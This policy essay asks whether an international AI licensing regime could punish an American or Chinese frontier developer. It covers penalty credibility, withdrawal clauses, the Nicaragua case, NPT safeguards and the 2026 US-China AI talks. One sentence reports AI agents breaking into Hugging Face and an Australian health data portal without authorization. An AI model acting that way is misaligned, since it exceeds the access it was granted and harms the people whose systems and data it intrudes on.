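# Whether an international AI regime could sanction a superpower's national champion

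## What it would mean to sanction a national AI champion

An international AI regime is a set of rules on artificial intelligence (AI) agreed between countries, together with the bodies that monitor and apply them. No such regime governs frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but several proposals would create one. Under many of them, a developer could build a frontier system only while it or its host country held an approval under common rules, and a serious breach would end that approval. National regulators already license airlines, banks and nuclear plants in this way.

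Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and both governments believe they must not fall behind in AI. An international body might be able to withdraw permission from a laboratory in a small country without much trouble, but it is far less clear that it could do the same to a company backed by the US or Chinese government.

### The terms

A license is permission to develop frontier AI, granted under common international rules. Revoking a license means withdrawing it as a penalty for breaking its terms. Proposals differ on who would hold the license and who would enforce it. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body would approve countries instead of companies. A draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would have the United States and China lead the enforcing coalition.

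News reports use "license" to mean an export license, which a single government issues under its own law to allow the sale of a product abroad. The US government grants these licenses to companies that want to sell advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most powerful chip Chinese buyers can obtain this way. An export license does not give anyone permission to develop AI, and no international body takes part in the decision to grant it.

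A national champion is a company whose success its government treats as a national interest and protects, whether or not the state owns the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, yet US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Such protection often comes with government control. President Donald Trump told reporters the same month that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, and he announced penalties for those that try, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

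"Superpower" refers below to the United States or China, and "to sanction" means to penalize, not to approve.

### Whom the penalty hits

A regime that finds a violation can penalize the company, penalize the government that hosts it, or restrict the country's access to trade. The choice determines who must carry out the penalty and who bears the burden.

Revocation targets the company. The international body withdraws the developer's license, and the developer is then supposed to stop work. But the body has no police, and the data centers, the staff and most of the money are in the host country, so the order takes effect only if the host government enforces it. Other governments can refuse to sell the company chips, bar its products from their markets, freeze its assets or forbid their investors to fund it, but these measures work only to the extent that the company depends on foreigners.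 The United States has apparently used measures of this type already. *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, reports that China's Commerce Ministry complained on 1 December 2026 that the US Treasury had sanctioned a Chinese AI startup and its investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. The ministry said the charge had no factual basis.

A penalty on the host government punishes it for failing to control the company. The regime could suspend the government's vote, cancel its certification, or shut it out of whatever safety research and technology the members share. Such a penalty suits a treaty, whose parties are states. How much it hurts depends on how much the state values membership, and a country that believes it is ahead may not want what the members share. After his September summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said, "When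 you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trade penalties, such as tariffs, import bans or a refusal to export something the country needs, affect parts of the economy that had nothing to do with the violation. They could cause much larger losses than any penalty on one company, but the enforcing countries also lose more, because their exporters lose customers and their factories lose suppliers.

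American chip controls show how this works in AI. Washington first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and has since extended the rules several times, most recently to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in third countries. The latest restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. They have also pushed the industry toward domestic suppliers. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training the next generation of its Qwen model on in-house chips. The controls are an imperfect precedent for a regime, though, because the United States imposes them on its own authority and for its own security. China never accepted a rule that they enforce, and there is no specific demand it could meet to have them lifted. The controls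 are fair evidence that a trade measure can slow a developer down, but they don't show whether a penalty under common rules would change a developer's behavior.

### From a company's breach to a dispute between states

Suppose an international body revokes the license of a developer in a superpower. If the host government closes the developer's data centers, the penalty works, and the matter stays between the company and its regulator. If it refuses, the company's breach becomes the government's, and anyone pursuing the case must pursue it against the state.

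A government has several reasons to refuse. It may regard the company's lead as part of its own security, as Bessent's remark suggests. It may doubt the finding, particularly if the evidence comes from foreign inspectors or a rival's intelligence service. And if the countries calling for the penalty have competing companies, it can easily see the penalty as an attempt to hold its own country back. Both superpowers already make similar accusations. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in December that Washington was abusing export controls and building a "technological iron curtain". Trump described pressure to slow down as an effort to stop American progress.

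The Commerce Ministry's complaint of 1 December is a small example of how a penalty on one company can quickly become part of a dispute between heads of state. The complaint included the sanctions on the startup in a long list of grievances, alongside telecommunications rules, limits on remote access to computing power, restrictions on American investment in China and the blacklisting of Chinese firms. The ministry said these measures departed from the understanding that the two presidents had reached. However, an American warning about investment risks in China prompted the complaint, not the sanctions on the startup, and a protest alone does the United States no harm.

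Governments can also retaliate in ways that companies cannot. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which American manufacturers need for semiconductors and defense systems. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a report from the US government's international broadcaster. China has since suspended the ban, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, but a separate prohibition on exports to American military users remains in force.

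Governments sometimes restrain their own champions. The US government limits what Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, may sell to Chinese customers, and in December 2026 a congressional hearing examined allegations that Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. But that rule was American, and the government wanted it enforced. A regime would require a government to punish its champion under a rule it shares with rivals, possibly after a finding it disputes, and that is harder. If the government agrees that the breach was serious, no dispute between states need arise, so the regime is tested when the government disagrees.

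### When a penalty is credible

A penalty is credible when the target expects the enforcers to impose it and expects to lose more from it than from complying. The enforcers decide whether to impose the penalty and the target decides whether to comply, and each decision can be written as an inequality.

The target decides whether to comply. It does so if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the enforcers impose the penalty and keep it up, L is the loss that the penalty causes, and G is what the target gains by defying the rule. The product p × L is the expected loss. A penalty worth 40 that has an even chance of arriving counts as a loss of 20, and a target with more than 20 to gain will take the risk. "Keep it up" is an important part of the definition of p, because a target that expects the enforcers to lose patience after a few months can simply wait.

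The enforcers decide whether to act. They do so if

B > C + q × R

where B is the value to them of upholding the rule, C is what the penalty costs them directly (lost exports, for instance), q is the chance that the target retaliates, and R is the harm that its retaliation would do. B includes the danger that the enforcers avert in the case at hand and also the warning to others who might break the rule later.

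The two conditions are connected through p. If the target can see that the enforcers would lose by acting, it has no reason to believe they will act. So when the second condition fails, p falls, and the first condition usually fails too. A severe penalty in a treaty does not help if everyone can tell that nobody would impose it.

The following example is invented. It compares a weak member of a regime with a superpower, in arbitrary units that are the same throughout.

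| Quantity | Weak member | Superpower |
|---|---|---|
| G, gain from defiance | 10 | 50 |
| L, loss from the penalty | 40 | 60 |
| p, chance of a lasting penalty | 0.8 | 0.8 (assumed at first) |
| **Expected loss, p × L** | **32** | **48** |
| B, value of upholding the rule | 15 | 30 |
| C, enforcers' own cost | 3 | 20 |
| q, chance of retaliation | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| R, harm from retaliation | 5 | 40 |
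| **Enforcers' expected cost, C + q × R** | **4** | **56** |

For the weak member, both conditions hold by a wide margin. The enforcers gain 15 from upholding the rule and lose 4 by doing so, so they act. The member would gain 10 by breaking the rule but expects to lose 32 as a result, so it complies. Even if the weak member were certain to retaliate, the enforcers' loss would rise only to 8, still well below 15. The member would also comply at any p above 0.25, so the enforcers could be fairly unreliable and the rule would still hold.

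The superpower's violation matters more to the enforcers, so the benefit of acting, B, is twice as high, at 30. But their losses have risen by a much larger factor. They lose 20 directly and expect to lose another 36 through retaliation, for a total of 56, so they do not act. The superpower can make the same calculation, so p drops from the assumed 0.8 toward zero and its expected loss drops too, while its gain from defiance is still 50.

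Even with p at 0.8, the superpower would defy the rule, since 48 is less than 50. It would comply only if p were above about 0.83 or the penalty were somewhat heavier. So fixing one condition alone may not be enough. If some arrangement removed the threat of retaliation, bringing q down to zero, the enforcers would act, because 30 is more than 20, but an 80 percent chance of a lasting penalty would still leave the superpower slightly better off defying the rule. Raising L to 70 would be enough to make it comply (0.8 × 70 = 56), but a heavier penalty normally means cutting more trade, which raises C and gives the superpower more reason to retaliate hard.

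Nobody has measured any of these quantities for the United States or China, and the answer depends on them. If the chance of retaliation fell below 0.25 and everything else stayed the same, the enforcers would find it worthwhile to act even against the superpower. People who disagree about whether a superpower can be punished are therefore largely disagreeing about how big q, R and G are, and whether good design can change them.

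Two simplifications in the inequalities matter particularly for AI. The first is that they treat the enforcers as a single actor, when in practice there would be several governments. Each would bear its own share of C and R, but all would benefit if the rule were upheld, so each has a reason to let the others act first. That makes enforcement harder than the example suggests. The second concerns G, the gain from defiance. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military or economic dominance may value G so highly that no penalty available to the enforcers could outweigh it. A government that fears losing control of the technology may consider G low or even negative. If G is negative, the government would stop the company without any threat from abroad.

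### How matters stand in late 2026

No international body licenses frontier AI developers, so none can revoke a license. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI's risks, but through officials who mainly handle trade. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site udn. Negotiators would discuss any AI complaint raised there alongside tariffs and mineral exports.

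Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the next round would take place in November. The American statement described much the same arrangement, but used the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".

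The channel is for notification, but its scope is still open because the White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites in either country. Hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

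Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A licensing regime would need both too, since unreported breaches cannot be punished. The channel could be a step toward such a regime, but it contains no penalty, and a government that stayed silent about an incident would lose only some trust.

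The United States firmly opposed binding rules. Trump told reporters after the September summit that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned against any "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control".

At home the administration chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*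 (September 2026). The accord does not grant permission to operate, so a company that ignored it would have no such permission to lose and would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

The tone shifted a little in November. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or how they would apply. Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military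 SI* reports that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor it. Around the same time, Trump still declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn. Whether the delegations met that day is unconfirmed, and no result from the round is known. Expectations had been modest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect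 from US-China AI safety talks*.

Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned round of talks, proposed the narrower subject of what developers must do before they release a system. A license would need such duties as its terms, and the two governments have not announced any shared ones.

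## The view that only weaker members can be punished

Suppose that Washington and Beijing did agree on such duties and made them the terms of a license. The most pessimistic view is that the regime could then punish developers in smaller countries but never a leading American or Chinese company. This view depends only on a superpower being able to protect its champion at each stage, not on superpowers being unusually lawless. A superpower can block the decision to punish, compensate its champion for its losses, leave the regime, or refuse from the start to sign any rule that would burden it heavily.

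### Blocking the decision

Someone has to decide whether a violation has occurred and whether to impose a penalty, and a superpower will usually have a say. The clearest precedent is a ruling on 27 June 1986 by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, that the United States had violated international law through hostile acts against Nicaragua, where it was backing an armed rebellion. The judges held that the United States had to stop at once and pay reparations, but it did neither.

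Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, when a country does not carry out a judgment, the other party can turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures to give effect to it. Nicaragua's ambassador, Nora Astorga, asked for an emergency meeting on that basis in her *Letter Dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*. India's representative thought this was perhaps the first time any government had used the article.

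The American ambassador, Vernon Walters, replied that his country had never consented to the Court's jurisdiction in the case, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting* (1986). He added that 11 of the Council's 14 other members did not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and that the other three accepted it only with reservations. Four days before Walters spoke, President Ronald Reagan signed a law authorizing aid to the rebels.

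The vote came on 28 October. The draft resolution, which the UN Security Council (1986) circulated on behalf of five of its members, urgently called for "full and immediate compliance" and asked the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed, but it contained no sanction. The Council's table of meetings for the year lists 11 votes in favor, three abstentions and one vote against, the American veto. The United States had already vetoed a draft from the same five countries in July. So it used its veto to stop the Council from asking it to obey a judgment, before anyone had proposed a penalty.

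Nicaragua v. United States is strong evidence about bodies in which a superpower holds a veto, but governments can design a body without one. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade regime that preceded the World Trade Organization, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and governments later gave up that power. In an AI regime, though, the United States and China would help write the voting rules, and both would have reason to ask for a veto. Even if neither got one, a ruling against either of them might be impossible to enforce, as the International Court of Justice's judgment against the United States was in June 1986.

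### Replacing what the company loses

If a decision to revoke does pass, the developer could lose foreign customers, investors and suppliers. Its government can respond by lending it money, buying its products for ministries and the armed forces, and steering domestic customers toward it. Any government can do some of this, but a small country soon runs out of money and customers. The United States and China have home markets large enough to keep a frontier developer in business, and their armed forces would want its models anyway.

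Support of this kind shifts losses from the company to the treasury but does not reduce the country's total loss. In the invented units of the earlier example, if a penalty costs the champion 60 and the treasury gives it 50, the company loses only 10, but the country is still 60 worse off. The company then has little reason to obey the regime. The government still has some reason to comply, unless it values the company's lead enough to bear the loss willingly.

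Money can also replace lost revenue more easily than lost equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) list inputs that one country can withhold from another, including chip-printing lithography machines, advanced packaging and trained engineers. They cite estimates that this leverage has a half-life of five to ten years, in a section they say an AI model largely wrote. They also describe how restricted goods leak. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

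A Chinese champion is therefore more exposed to sanctions than its government's budget would suggest, though its exposure probably shrinks every year. American developers also depend on foreign suppliers, but many of those suppliers are in countries allied with the United States, whose governments would have to help punish their main protector.

### Leaving

Most treaties of this kind let a member withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, lets a state leave if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar clause, and the United States withdrew under it in 2002. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined these and other arms and environmental treaties and found that they mainly regulate how a single state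 may leave, and that none set out specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

Omitting the withdrawal clause would not fully prevent withdrawal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw if all parties consent, if they originally meant to permit it, or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but it must show that nobody foresaw the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and that the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks a member of an AI agreement could meet this test if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A determined state can also leave without meeting any of these conditions. The United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate,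 but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

The possibility of exit puts a ceiling on what a regime can threaten. Let V be everything that a state would lose by leaving, not counting its new freedom to ignore the rule. If the regime imposes a penalty larger than V, the state does better to leave and lose only V. The most that it can lose is therefore the smaller of L and V, and the condition for compliance given earlier, p × L > G, becomes

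p × min(L, V) > G

In the earlier example, the superpower gained 50 by defying the rule and lost 60 from the penalty. If it values membership at only 45, the most it can lose from the penalty is 45, so it will defy the rule even if the penalty is certain, and doubling the penalty would not change that. The weak member, which gained 10 from defiance and faced an 80 percent chance of a lasting penalty, complies if it values membership at more than 12.5.

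The ceiling is low only for penalties that end with membership, such as a suspended vote or lost access to shared research. Other countries can keep an embargo or tariff in place after a state leaves, and the harm from those measures then counts toward V. A regime whose members would keep restricting trade with a state that left can threaten a much larger penalty than one that can only expel it, provided the members are willing to bear the cost.

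A notice period delays the exit, but perhaps not for long. Finke recommends four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, and members would need time to react if an outsider started to catch up. In a set of 86 international agreements, 28 percent had notice periods of about that length or less. Finke did not choose the figure with penalties in mind, but under such a clause a superpower facing a penalty of several years would have to endure it as a member for only four months.

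### Signing only what costs little

A superpower that foresees trouble can also avoid it by choosing its treaties carefully. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave the classic statement of this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They define a treaty's depth as how much it changes states' behavior from what it would be without the treaty. They argue that most treaties are shallow, and that this is why states keep them with so little enforcement. They compare such states to school orchestras that make few mistakes because they play easy pieces.

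The model has two states that start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Each would gain by cheating while the other complies, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cut gets larger, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. Even the harshest threat in the model, ending cooperation forever, supports a cut of no more than about 37 percent.

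A superpower that leaves a regime permanently or is expelled suffers roughly this maximum punishment. The 37 percent figure depends on assumptions about tariffs and a 5 percent interest rate, so it cannot be applied to AI. But the same logic limits what any regime can demand of its members if its worst threat is to end cooperation.

Downs and colleagues find the expected pattern in arms control. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the second agreement, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its parties cheated. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

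The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty are among the exceptions. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the other treaty cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent, both without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts may look deeper than they were because they are measured against the behavior of a Soviet system that no longer existed. That answer is less convincing for the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Superpowers sometimes accept deep limits without any threat of punishment, at least when their political relationship is changing.

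The argument implies that a good compliance record in an AI regime could be misleading. A superpower might join a regime that requires safety tests its companies already run. Its compliance would be excellent, but would give the other members almost no evidence about whether they could stop a training run that its government wanted. Downs and colleagues mention that a regime can get deeper rules by admitting only states that will rarely need to break them. An AI regime can hardly do that, since without the United States and China it would miss most of the leading developers.

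### When only reputation is left

Finke's paper describes what reasons to comply would remain if all of this is right. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used to train an AI system. Some proposals would give each signatory a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development. Finke hopes governments will build such a system but assumes they have not. The great powers would then be subject to "only minor material factors", and their main reason to comply would be the damage that a violation did to their reputation.

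This conclusion follows from the assumption, so it is not independent evidence that superpowers are beyond punishment. Finke's further point about reputation is more useful. A reputation for keeping agreements matters most to a country that expects to keep trading with others, and Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI will gain much from trade with those without it. A government that expected AI to make it self-sufficient would care less about being trusted. The Nicaragua case also suggests that concern for reputation may not restrain a superpower, since the United States accepted the embarrassment of two vetoes within three months and continued to support the rebels.

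### Whether treaties bind the United States more than China

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that a treaty would not bind the two superpowers equally. American companies would more or less obey, they argue, because the rule of law backs a treaty once the United States has joined it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also think that China, which is behind in the most capable models and in hardware, would gain from anything that slowed the leader down. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, had made the claim more briefly, writing that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

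The evidence for this is thin. Dodge and Hochberg say that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, but the only concrete case they cite is an article on the decline of the American telecom equipment industry. Their arms control examples are Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union, and they document no Chinese violation of an arms control treaty. McBride and Thierer point out that China refused to sign a nonbinding blueprint on military AI, but that refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing readily signs agreements it intends to ignore.

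Dodge and Hochberg write that American institutions ruled out cheating while arms agreements were in force. A Chinese official could cite the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, both American ships, as counterexamples. The United States also rejected the Court's judgment in 1986 and then blocked the Council from endorsing it. It sponsored more than ten years of negotiations on the Law of the Sea, and then a new administration found the result unacceptable. The official could add that the Chinese government needs no lawsuit to close a data center, so it might enforce a rule faster than Washington if it wanted to.

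Still, the American complaint is probably partly right. A company or a citizens' group may be able to sue to make the US government follow its own law, and an independent press is more likely to expose a breach. Outsiders would find it harder to learn whether Beijing was enforcing a rule against a favored company. But if American courts did enforce the license terms, the regime could punish an American champion, and the claim that it could punish only weaker members would be wrong about the United States. Enforcement by the courts would last only as long as the United States remained a member and Congress left the law unchanged.

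### Compliance without punishment

All the arguments above rest on the assumption that a rule without a credible penalty does little. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, reject it, arguing that most compliance never depended on punishment. They agree that sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. Downs and colleagues quote them as saying that unilateral sanctions are deeply suspect as a way to enforce treaties because only major powers can impose them.

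Those who expect states to comply with treaties give three reasons. First, governments have limited time and do not keep reassessing whether each treaty is in their interest. Once a rule is in place, officials follow it routinely, and anyone who proposes to break it has to persuade the rest. Second, states consent to their treaties, often after years of negotiation in which they work out their interests, so the result usually suits them reasonably well. Third, governments feel some obligation to keep their word and expect others to do so. In their view, states that fall short do so more often because the text is unclear or they lack capacity than because they decided to cheat, and the remedy is clearer rules, technical help and more openness.

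Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure how often states comply in general, so they treat the propensity to comply as a useful assumption for studying treaties rather than a finding. Downs and colleagues object that a high rate of compliance would prove little, because states choose treaties that are easy to keep.

They also reexamine a favorite example of the other side, the rules against oil pollution from tankers. For more than two decades after 1954, limits on discharges had little success. A later rule required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though the equipment was expensive. This rule worked better both because it was easier to check and because port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day.

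The more a government expects to gain by breaking a rule on frontier AI, the less the reply of Chayes and Chayes applies. Routine is a good reason to expect compliance with duties such as filing reports, admitting inspectors and running tests, which officials would handle without asking the president. But if a government believed that one more training run could give it a lasting military advantage, its leaders would make the decision, and they would reconsider whether to comply rather than follow routine. Chayes and Chayes accept that states know they can violate their commitments "in a crunch".

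The argument from interests weakens too, because a treaty reflects what governments wanted when they signed it. Finke expects a government's view of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than its views in most other fields. A state that joined while it was behind in AI might weigh those risks and benefits differently a year later, after a breakthrough.

The argument from a sense of obligation is stronger, because other countries would react to a breach. Chayes and Chayes argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defense with no ABM Treaty in place, the United States would have made a limited military or political response. Building one in violation of the treaty would have provoked a hostile reaction across the board and endangered cooperation for a long time. A superpower that broke an AI agreement would risk the same reaction. But a hostile reaction is itself a kind of punishment,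 even if no treaty prescribes it. It deters only a government that still expects to need the others' cooperation afterward, and the government most tempted to break the agreement is the one that doesn't expect to need it.

Their reply is strongest if a superpower joins because it fears the technology. Finke assumes that the signatories regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. A government with that fear gains little from defecting and may restrain its own champion without being threatened. Downs and colleagues also allow for this, accepting that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they add that policymakers know little about how to cause such changes deliberately.

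## The view that superpowers should be exempt, as in the nuclear order

If a regime cannot punish a superpower, its designers could exempt the United States and China from the rules that nobody can enforce against them, and concentrate on keeping every other country from building dangerous systems. Governments made roughly this choice about nuclear weapons in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

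An exemption can be formal or de facto. A formal exemption is written into the treaty, so the exempt state breaks no rule when it does what others may not. A state with a de facto exemption has a legal duty, but nobody can make it comply. The five oldest nuclear powers have a formal exemption from the ban on nuclear weapons and a de facto exemption from their duty to negotiate disarmament.

### Two classes of state

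The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses a cutoff date, rather than a list of names, to determine which countries may keep nuclear weapons. Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. The treaty dates from July 1968, after the cutoff, so no country could rush a test to qualify. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

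The other members bear most of the burden. Under Article II they promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III they accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The five have neither duty, but they promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them, and in Article VI, along with all other members, to negotiate toward disarmament.

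Every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, also agrees not to supply nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. The exempt countries were among the main suppliers, so this rule made them enforcers as well.

The exemption is hard to remove because amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the votes of a majority of its members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any one of the five can therefore block an amendment that would end its status.

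### Inspection by invitation

By May 2023 the IAEA had concluded comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 countries, according to its *Safeguards agreements*. These cover all nuclear material under a country's control. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements instead. According to the IAEA's *Legally Bound*, each state offers a list of facilities and the IAEA may select some of them. The American offer excludes activities of direct national security significance.

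The Agency selects few facilities. In 2022 it had one storage site under safeguards in the United States, one in Russia, and a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China, according to the website Hiroshima for Peace, which draws on the Agency's annual report. The five made their offers mainly to allay other countries' concern that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, rather than to catch violations, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page from ONR, the British nuclear regulator.

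The five recognized nuclear-weapon states may withdraw material from safeguards. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, quotes the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 that the nuclear material in their selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards as their agreements allow. A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement would violate it by moving such material into a weapons program.

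An AI regime that followed this pattern would let the US government offer a few data centers for inspection and withhold the ones that train models for its armed forces. Inspectors could gain experience at the sites offered, and foreign companies would have less reason to complain of unequal treatment. But the inspectors would be unlikely to find anything the government wanted to hide.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

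A suspected violation starts with a difference, sometimes a small one, between what a country has declared and what inspectors find. In North Korea the difference was at first 60 grams of nuclear material, below the 100 grams that technically count as a discrepancy, according to *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015). Safeguards staff debated at length, then informed the IAEA's Director General because the country had been evasive and they suspected that there was more.

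The Director General may try to settle the matter quietly with the government. If that fails, he reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) explains that in practice the Board decides for itself whether to report noncompliance to the UN Security Council, although Article XII.C of the Agency's 1957 statute provides that it "shall" do so. The Board prefers consensus, tends to ask for more inspections, and is reluctant to refer a fellow member to the Council. The member states have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance.

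The Board's own penalties are weak. It can cut technical assistance, ask for equipment back and suspend a country's membership rights. Findlay writes that it has rarely done so because the country might respond by leaving the Agency and perhaps the treaty. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members or authorize the use of force. Its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

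The North Korean case went through nearly all of these steps. In February 1993 the United States showed the Board satellite images of a trench that ran from a laboratory to an underground waste tank. No government had shared such intelligence with the Board before. The Board called for a special inspection, and North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in noncompliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against. The Security Council did not adopt a resolution until 11 May, and because of Chinese opposition it "called upon" North Korea to comply instead of demanding that it do so. In June 1994 the Board suspended most technical assistance, and North Korea left the Agency three days later.

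This is the limit on penalties described earlier. The Board took away something North Korea could do without, and North Korea gave up the rest of its membership too. The case also shows that a veto can shield a superpower's neighbor as well as the superpower itself, since China weakened the resolution without having to vote against it.

If one of the five nuclear-weapon states broke its safeguards agreement, for example by secretly removing material from a facility it had offered for inspection, the case would end at the Security Council. The accused state could veto any measure there, as the United States did after the Nicaragua judgment. This rarely comes up in nuclear matters because the treaty places few rules on the five that inspectors could catch them breaking.

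### Whom the Board has found in violation

Eight safeguards cases between 1991 and 2015 led to special reports to the Board or the Council. The table follows Findlay's account and adds the outcomes for Iran and Syria.

| Country and year | What the Board did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Found noncompliance, 31 votes to 1, and reported it | The Security Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm after its defeat in the Gulf War |
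| Romania, 1992 | Reported past noncompliance "for information purposes" | The Council took no action |
| North Korea, 1993 | Found noncompliance, 28 votes to 2, and reported it | North Korea left the Agency and later built nuclear weapons; UN sanctions came after its first test |
| Libya, 2004 | Found past noncompliance and reported it for information only | Libya surrendered its equipment, and the Council welcomed its cooperation |
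| Iran, 2005 | Found noncompliance and reported it the next year | The Council imposed sanctions; a 2015 agreement suspended or ended most of them |
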